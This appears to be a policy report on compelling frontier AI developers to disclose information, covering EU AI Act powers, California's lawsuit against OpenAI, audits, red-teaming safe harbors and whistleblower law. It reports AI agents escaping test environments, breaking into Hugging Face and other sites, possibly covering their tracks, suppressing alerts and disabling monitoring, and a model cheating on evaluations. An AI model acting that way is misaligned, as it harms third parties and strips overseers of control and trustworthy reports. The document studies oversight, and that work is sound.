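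Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants, monitors their performance data and shares lessons among them. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

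Utilities accept this partly because of peer pressure. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members for change because an accident at one plant affects every operator. But peer pressure can't be the whole explanation, because chemical executives also faced it at regular meetings, and it had no measurable effect on pollution.

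Nuclear operators also share the cost of a disaster. American Nuclear Insurers covers up to $500 million of liability per site, and beyond that the operators of all working commercial reactors contribute premiums after the accident. One utility's carelessness can therefore cost the others money. Camacho reports that insurers also use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, this would explain why no utility has tried to operate without INPO membership.

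Besides the insurers, nuclear plants face a regulator, the NRC, that can close them. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a member. The NRC could then inspect the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

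INPO's effect on the safety of American reactors is hard to measure because every utility joined, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and cites 1998 MIT research that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so members have a financial reason to stay.

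New companies have not yet had these benefits, and many are reluctant to join. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, which had not joined, said it was too early to commit before it understood how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Nieh has defended a plan for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on a regulator that can act, the NRC could weaken the culture by relying on it too much.

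### Whether compulsion makes people less candid

A common objection to compulsory reporting is that regulators receive more documents but learn less than they would from people who speak freely. The argument is that if a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will cut it to what the law requires, and employees will write more cautiously.

The FAA's failed program of 1975 is the best evidence for this, but it doesn't show what happens when reporting is compulsory, because pilots could choose whether to report under both that program and its successor. The successor differed in who received the reports and how firmly the FAA promised not to punish people. AOPA credits the agency's deputy administrator, James Dow, with insisting on strong immunity. The episode shows that people keep quiet when they fear punishment, which can happen even when reporting is voluntary.

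King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because the law required factories to disclose their emissions. They worried that members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, might look dirtier than other companies simply because they reported more accurately. Any system that judges companies by their own figures has this problem.

X's reports show how little a company can disclose while formally complying with the law. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot, as a potential risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make at least 23,000 sexual images of children. One of the reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".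 It is hard to blame the legal requirement for the omission, because X had already abandoned its voluntary arrangements before the law applied and might have produced no reports without it.

Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, which are difficult to hide anyway, and the immunity rules don't cover them. Those rules protect voluntary reports of near misses that the authorities would otherwise never hear about. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the most serious AI incidents but has no comparable protection for a developer that voluntarily reports a less serious one.

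### How frontier AI differs

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws on aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary initiatives can be important in governing frontier AI. That seems right, but AI lacks several of the conditions that kept cooperation going in those industries.

Frontier AI has few firms, which should make voluntary cooperation easier to sustain. INPO had 27 members at the time of the NRC's report, and King and Lenox think its small size contributed to its success. But they also note that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear utilities. AI developers compete for the same customers, and none has to pay for another's accident. With so few companies, outsiders also lose much of their information about the industry if even one withdraws.

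AI products change much faster than reactors or chemical plants. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. The EU took 34 months to fine X, which is longer than the Seoul commitments had existed by December 2026. A similarly slow penalty against an AI developer would concern models that customers had long stopped using.

AI safety also has no settled measure. Regulators can count pounds of arsenic or emergency shutdowns and compare companies over ten years. For AI, even measures of ability can be unreliable, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests. Nobody could yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI developers, so a voluntary program might achieve nothing for years before anyone noticed.

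Finally, no long-established regulator backs AI developers' promises with the threat of penalties. The EU's powers over AI models are recent, and UK AISI and its American counterpart can't punish a company that refuses to work with them. This also limits what governments can offer in return for cooperation. Pilots value immunity because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licenses, but an AI developer has little reason to value protection from penalties it doesn't expect. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may change that, because a developer that fears being sued over its incidents has a reason to want a bargain like the pilots'.

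## What the law can compel from a developer that refuses

Several governments can now compel AI developers to disclose some information. How useful such a power is depends on who can demand information, what they can demand, how quickly the company has to answer and what the penalty is for refusing. The European Union has the broadest powers and Britain has almost none. In the United States, the states hold most of these powers.

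### The European Union

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Four articles of the Act set out what the Commission can do when a company doesn't cooperate.

- Article 91 lets it demand the technical documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company complies.
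- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, if the documents are insufficient or the model may pose a systemic risk. It can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts.
- Article 93 lets it call on a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
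- Article 101 lets it fine a company that refuses any of this, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Commission sets a deadline for an answer in each request, since the Act doesn't fix one. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, which may avoid a dispute but takes time.

The AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. But the Act has no penalty that accumulates daily until the company complies, while the EU's law on online platforms does. A very rich company could pay a fine and still withhold the documents, though it would then risk an order to take the model off the European market.

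The Commission sent binding requests for information in late August, within a month of gaining the power. By early December, no resulting fine or order was publicly known. That isn't surprising, since the Commission must share its preliminary findings with a company and hear its reply before imposing a fine.

These powers are weakest for the models outsiders know least about. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no right to examine a model used only by the company's own engineers. A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that handled both images and text, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

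A developer that declines to sign the Code of Practice faces no penalty for refusing, but it keeps all its duties under the Act and takes on extra paperwork and some legal uncertainty. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can cite the Code as evidence of compliance, while other developers have to show compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

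### American states

California's SB 53 entitles officials to a fixed set of documents: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk. It doesn't let Cal OES demand access to a model or inspect a company's premises. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and he has to persuade a court to impose it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand much more under older laws. He has a general power to subpoena records during an investigation, and if a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it doesn't. The state also has extra leverage over OpenAI because Bonta helped clear the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which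 relays a Politico report, the agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. No comparable agreement is known to cover Anthropic, Google or Meta.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. Illinois has added an audit requirement, starting in 2028, that neither New York nor California has.

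### Washington

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into leading AI developers. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can first ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, and if the company still refuses, the FTC has to go to federal court to enforce it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order or settlement.

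The FTC inquiry could reach internal records that no AI law covers. But the agency's authority rests mainly on what companies tell their customers, so it has less to test when a developer publishes few safety claims. The president also chooses the agency's chair, and President Trump has called warnings about AI safety a hoax.

No federal law compels a developer to submit a model for testing. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and so is the review system that Trump ordered in June. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report on their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending that requirement. Congress may create new powers, but according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, three proposals for emergency powers in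 California and Congress were still proposals on 23 November 2026.

Congress had not overridden the state laws by then either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president's order can't repeal a state statute. Bonta has warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI, given its past gridlock on the subject, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. If Congress did override the states without passing a rule of its own, most of the American powers described in this section would disappear immediately.

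### Britain

No British statute compels a developer to let UK AISI test a model. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's approach to frontier AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include "Lack of statutory powers for model access" and the absence of independent verification, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop a dangerous system.

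British regulators have strong powers in related fields. The data protection regulator can demand information about personal data, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from online services covered by the Online Safety Act. Neither power is meant for finding out whether an unreleased model can design a weapon or evade its monitors. A committee report doesn't bind the government, so for now a developer that refuses to cooperate with UK AISI risks only displeasing ministers.

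| Authority | What it can demand | How fast | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, information, access to a model, changes or withdrawal | By a date the Commission sets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | The documents listed in SB 53; other records by subpoena | 15 days for an incident report; a judge decides a disputed subpoena | Up to $1 million per violation; contempt for defying a court order |
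| New York, from January 2027 | Similar documents to California's | 72 hours for an incident report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | By a date in the demand, then at a court's pace | A court order, and contempt for defying it |
| UK AISI | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing |

### California's suit against OpenAI

The best test so far of what an American state can do began with the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. IBTimes UK reports that the company said at the time it would provide information about the incident and its response.

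Bonta, the California Attorney General, found OpenAI's answers inadequate and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the answers as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state's "detailed questions" remained unanswered.

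The suit makes two claims, and neither depends on SB 53. The first uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that the company let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

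Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and return any money or property it gained unfairly. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC.

The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. Under either count, the court-ordered changes could easily cost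 OpenAI more than the penalties.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. It also says it has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and will continue to, according to CBS News. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new method of identifying agents that act against instructions. Bonta's account of the subpoena is only one side's, and no court has ruled on any of this.

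The suit may get the state more information even if the state never wins. Once a civil case is under way, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and the judge can punish a party that withholds information. Bonta would still have to fight over trade secrets and the scope of each demand.

### Whether such suits discourage disclosure

The complaint draws heavily on what OpenAI disclosed about itself.

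| What the state relies on | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported the attack; OpenAI identified its models as the attackers |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office |
| Agents inside the company suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI published this in October |
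| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI published this research in November |
| OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments | OpenAI's public statements |
| AI progress may soon lead to an irreversible loss of control | Current and former OpenAI employees |
| Agents broke into other websites and databases | OpenAI and third parties |

The Associated Press account of the complaint mentions the October and November publications. Bonta also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Such knowledge can matter in a nuisance case, as it did when California courts held lead-paint manufacturers liable for promoting the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. A cautious lawyer who read the complaint might therefore advise a developer to publish fewer promises, warnings and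 incident reports.

Whether a company saves money by hiding an incident depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it and how much discovery would cost. Suppose disclosure would cost the company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the incident anyway. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless discovery would cost more than $50 million. If the chance of discovery were 50%, that threshold would fall to $20 million. A $1 million penalty for concealment would add little incentive to disclose. If discovery would otherwise cost the same $10 million as disclosure, the penalty would raise that to $11 million, and disclosure would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above about 91%.

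Real companies also gain from disclosure, since it warns victims and earns some trust, and most have employees who would object to a cover-up. But the calculation shows why lawsuits based on voluntary admissions can discourage companies from admitting later problems that nobody else is likely to discover.

OpenAI's behavior so far is only weak evidence on whether legal action discourages disclosure. It published the October and November findings after it knew that California was investigating, which suggests that an investigation alone didn't stop it from publishing. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which included unflattering results, came out the day after the suit, but OpenAI had probably finished it by then. The company's next serious incident will provide better evidence, if its account can be compared with its full description of the attack on Hugging Face.

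Saying little didn't protect OpenAI either, since its thin answers to the subpoena became one of the state's complaints. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, but the November suit doesn't include it. Anthropic had searched its own logs and published what it found, but it had also caused much less damage, so its absence from the suit doesn't prove that candor is safe.

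Suits like this one probably discourage voluntary accounts of incidents more than they discourage research papers or system cards, which help a company in other ways. A legislature could reduce the effect by protecting prompt disclosure. California's rules of evidence already prevent a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove fault, so companies needn't fear fixing problems. But the rule doesn't cover a report that explains what went wrong.

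### How many models pass during a dispute

A developer can also resist by delaying. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI released a new flagship model roughly every two months. At that rate, a developer could release about one flagship for every two months that a legal process lasts.

| Process | Length | New flagships |
|---|---|---|
| California's subpoena to OpenAI, up to the lawsuit | 7 weeks | About 1 |
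| xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, up to the appeal hearing | 11 months | About 5 |
| The EU's investigation of X, up to the fine | 24 months | 12 |
| California's pelvic mesh case, up to the trial judgment | 44 months | 22 |

The first row has already come true, because GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale the day after Bonta sued. Nuisance cases can take longer than any of these. Santa Clara County sued the lead-paint companies in 2000, and they settled for $305 million in 2019.

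Delay doesn't always favor the company. xAI has remained subject to the training-data law throughout its challenge. A judge can also issue a temporary order within weeks if the danger looks urgent.

How much a delay harms the public depends on what officials asked for. If they wanted to test, before release, whether a particular model could help someone make biological weapons, an answer two years later is useless. If they wanted to know how a company monitors its agents, a late answer may still be useful, since companies change their monitoring less often than their models. In 2028, officials could still learn a good deal about OpenAI's methods from the 80 losses of control. Duties that apply to every new model stay useful longer than demands about one model, because officials don't have to start a new dispute after each release.

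### What an inspection adds to a document

Even a successful demand usually produces documents that the company wrote, such as the safety frameworks under SB 53 or the technical documents that the European Commission can demand under Article 91. The threat of fines makes outright lies riskier, but the company still decides what to record.

Existing records are better evidence than answers written for a regulator. If the attorney general asks whether any agent escaped in June, the company can reply that it detected no escape, even if nobody checked. The alert logs and engineers' messages from that month would let him see whether anyone did. He would still depend on the company to search for the records, decide which are relevant and justify its redactions.

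An inspector can produce evidence that the developer doesn't have. Suppose 0.5% of a developer's 100,000 agent logs contain an escape that its monitoring missed. The developer could truthfully report that it knows of none. An inspector who picked 500 logs at random and examined each one carefully would have a chance of 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%, of finding at least one escape. With 50 logs, the chance falls to about 22%. If the developer picked the logs, finding no escapes would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

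An audit can come close to this or to a company's own statement, depending on its terms. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its written procedures, or who has to work from summaries, would miss every one of those escapes. Audits are also weaker because the company is the auditor's client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

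Governments also need people who can use the access they obtain. Bonta's office is building in-house expertise through a new AI oversight program, and one of Singer and Ziosi's co-authors on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Cal OES.

### California's proposals

Two days after Bonta sued, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give California many of the powers it lacks. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent bodies would test developers' compliance during training and before and after release. Officials could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

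CalMatters lists several changes that would make the state less dependent on what companies volunteer.

- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or expertise.
- State officials might assign auditors to companies, which now choose and hire their own.
- Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
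- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for them. The new recommendations would make their work compulsory. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that auditors would need sufficient access to the models and would give the state their unredacted findings. That would improve on the embedded assessments at OpenAI, where the company controls the terms.

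One proposal would let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but only after it had taken effect. The model would stay off during the court case, so delay would not help the developer as it usually does. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed.

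A shutdown power helps only if officials learn of the danger in time, and most of the evidence would still be inside the company. Bureau of AI argues that the triggers are undefined and the controls untested. The plan partly addresses the untested controls by requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. For the undefined triggers, continuous audits would matter more than the shutdown power, because an auditor with access to training could warn the state before an incident. The 48-hour rule would help less if the 48 hours still began only when the company discovered the incident.

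None of this is law. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", which are only part of the plan. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse every recommendation.

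## Information that does not need the developer's consent

While a court dealt with a developer's refusal to cooperate, outsiders could still learn some things about the company without its consent. They could learn from customers who use its products, employees willing to talk, any traces its agents leave on other people's computers, and photographs of its data centers taken from above. The developer can make most of this harder.

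### Testing a model that anyone can buy

Anyone with an account can test a publicly sold model from the day of its release. Gray Swan's public tracker shows how much outsiders can learn this way about models' cheating and resistance to attack.

Common faults are cheap to find, but finding rare ones can be expensive. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, a tester needs to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing sabotage at least once. At 50 cents a task, that costs $1,500, which a university can easily afford. If each task takes the model hours and costs $50, the total is $150,000.

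Customers also have to test the product with its safeguards on, and the developer can change it at any time, so results go out of date.

A developer can end this kind of testing by not selling the model to the public. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for approved partners, which shut out ordinary paying testers as well as UK AISI. The partners could run tests, but Anthropic chose them. Developers that publish a model's weights can't stop testing this way, because people who have downloaded the model can keep testing their copies.

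### Terms of service and protection for researchers

Even when a model is for sale, the contract may forbid the most useful tests. OpenAI's July 2026 terms for individual users ban attempts to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its June 2025 agreement for business customers has the same ban. A researcher who tries to get past a safeguard to see whether a criminal could is therefore breaking the contract.

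Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that leading companies' terms prohibit outside safety research and in effect threaten researchers with bans or legal action. That describes jailbreaking better than ordinary performance tests. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they varied a lot in how strict and specific they were. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) says that enforcement is often lax, but that researchers can't be sure in advance which tests are allowed because developers don't make this clear.

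The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains the two parts of the 2024 proposal. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from some liability, and a technical one would stop companies from suspending their accounts as a penalty. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The technical part probably matters more to most testers, because a suspension ends their work the same day, while a lawsuit may never come.

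Criminals could claim to be researchers to get this protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) responds that protection should depend on whether a tester followed disclosed rules, which someone can decide afterward. This works for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees an account asking about pathogens has to decide at once. Researchers would therefore also need a quick way to appeal.

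Companies can offer these protections without a law. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard text for companies to adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to exempt them from some of their terms. But the text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. If a company stopped cooperating, it could also withdraw its promise, and only a safe harbor in law would be sure to remain.

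### Victims, security firms and customers

Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents when it detected its own intruder, and another outsider, the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, caught them too. On 1 October 2026 Asymmetric Security published a detailed report on the agents' activity between March and 20 September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agents had taken data from 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most of the data was public, but the agents had also looked for exposed configuration files, created accounts and routed requests through other companies' services.

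Asymmetric had started work only days earlier, after press reports that the agents had hacked the Australian government and the US Department of Education. By then the earliest activity was about six months old, so outsiders can reconstruct months of activity quickly once they know where to look.

The investigation also had limits that more time would not have removed. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) notes that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had covered their tracks deliberately. The agents had used temporary email addresses and private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malware, which kept outsiders from seeing what data they had taken. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which relays a Financial Times report, adds that OpenAI is the main party with access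 to the agents' written reasoning, while victims have only some records.

It can also be hard to tell whose AI agents were responsible for suspicious activity. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce, before it became one of OpenAI's assessors, found suspicious activity on several federal and state government systems but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

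Despite these limits, victims and security firms can sometimes see what customers can't. Some of OpenAI's agents were still in training or evaluation when they reached government websites, so the traces they left gave outsiders some information about systems that weren't yet products. Outsiders get this information only as long as agents keep escaping. If a developer sealed its network properly, it would protect everyone else's computers, but outsiders would lose this source of information even if the model inside was deceiving its monitors every day.

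Business customers have logs of what a released model did in their own systems. These logs can reveal faults that no benchmark covers, but customers have little reason to publish them. A bank whose AI agent deleted records would probably complain to the developer first, and its contract may require it to keep the matter confidential.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can see an internal model directly, unlike the other sources in this section. Several spoke publicly in 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October that developers don't know how to stop models from developing goals of their own, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wrote after leaving that the company was not taking enough care from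 one launch to the next (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

Both men were well placed to judge, and Robinson knew how the company produced the documents that outsiders rely on. But their opinions about risk and company culture could only help an official decide what to ask for, not establish what a particular model did in a particular test.

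Employees who want to remain free to criticize a developer can risk losing their own money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to say they had signed it.

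A developer can make leaks rarer without threatening anyone, by telling fewer employees about each model. If twelve people know a test result rather than a thousand, a leak is less likely, and the company has a much better chance of identifying the source.

### What whistleblower law protects

California protects employees through a general law and the additions in SB 53. The table compares these protections with New York's law and a bill in Congress.

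| | California, general law | California, SB 53 | New York | Federal bill, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any employee | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Security weaknesses, violations of federal AI law, and failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
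| To whom | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate | A supervisor or a public body | The federal government |

The general law became much more useful when SB 53 took effect. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report a developer for making a misleading statement about its safety framework or failing to report a critical safety incident, because both now violate state law. This partly fills a gap in the other instruments, because someone who knows what the company left out can tell the attorney general.

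SB 53 also bans contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the text. A large developer must set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that an accused director doesn't receive the report. But LawAI thinks companies could often work out who made an anonymous report, and nothing explicitly bars them from trying.

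The fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent. According to National Law Review, covered employees can ask a court for a quick temporary order, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

A protected report may still not lead to action. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law.

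SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the public, even if the danger is imminent. Its list of recipients doesn't include outside assessors either, which could matter to the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn. Tomek Korbak, who links his firing to his contacts with METR, says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI says it found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

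On either account, SB 53 would probably not protect the conversations with METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. It might protect the researchers' warnings to their superiors, if those concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 11 September, about three weeks before the firings, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. If his account is right, OpenAI was more tolerant of public criticism than of detailed talk with an outside tester.

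The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, goes further by protecting some public disclosures when the danger is imminent. But it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most staff at the leading Western developers work in the United States.

### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 extended whistleblower protections to contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of amendments also took risk assessments of internal models out of public view and made their summaries confidential.

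The bill came out of a closed committee process on 29 August 2025 with one weakening amendment and had dozens more changes by 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later said he could not recall many of the details. His spokesman said the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics.

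Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the result by arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also have trade secrets to protect. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press but much weaker for confidential reports to an attorney general. American laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors anyway.

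The law lets a covered employee report a danger before anyone is hurt, provided it arises from a catastrophic risk. A comparison by San Francisco Public Press also overstates the critics' case when it describes employees as unprotected until harm occurs. LawAI reads the law more accurately and criticizes the threshold, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as very high and hard to calculate. An engineer who expects a model to kill 20 people would fall below that threshold and would have to find a violation of some law to report.

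The federal bill would cover contractors and former employees nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Governor Newsom's November recommendations would extend coverage to the same two groups in California.

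### Chips, cloud services and electricity

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates their power capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements. One method is to measure the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

An estimate of a site's power supply can show roughly how much computing a company could do there. Suppose a site can draw 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site can then run 200,000 chips. If each chip averages 40% of a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations, SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, in about two weeks.

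Estimates like this could help California find out which companies its law covers. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the threshold, although Anthropic and Google were clearly leading developers too.

Outside measurement can also contradict a company's paperwork. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, where the company had applied for a permit for 15.

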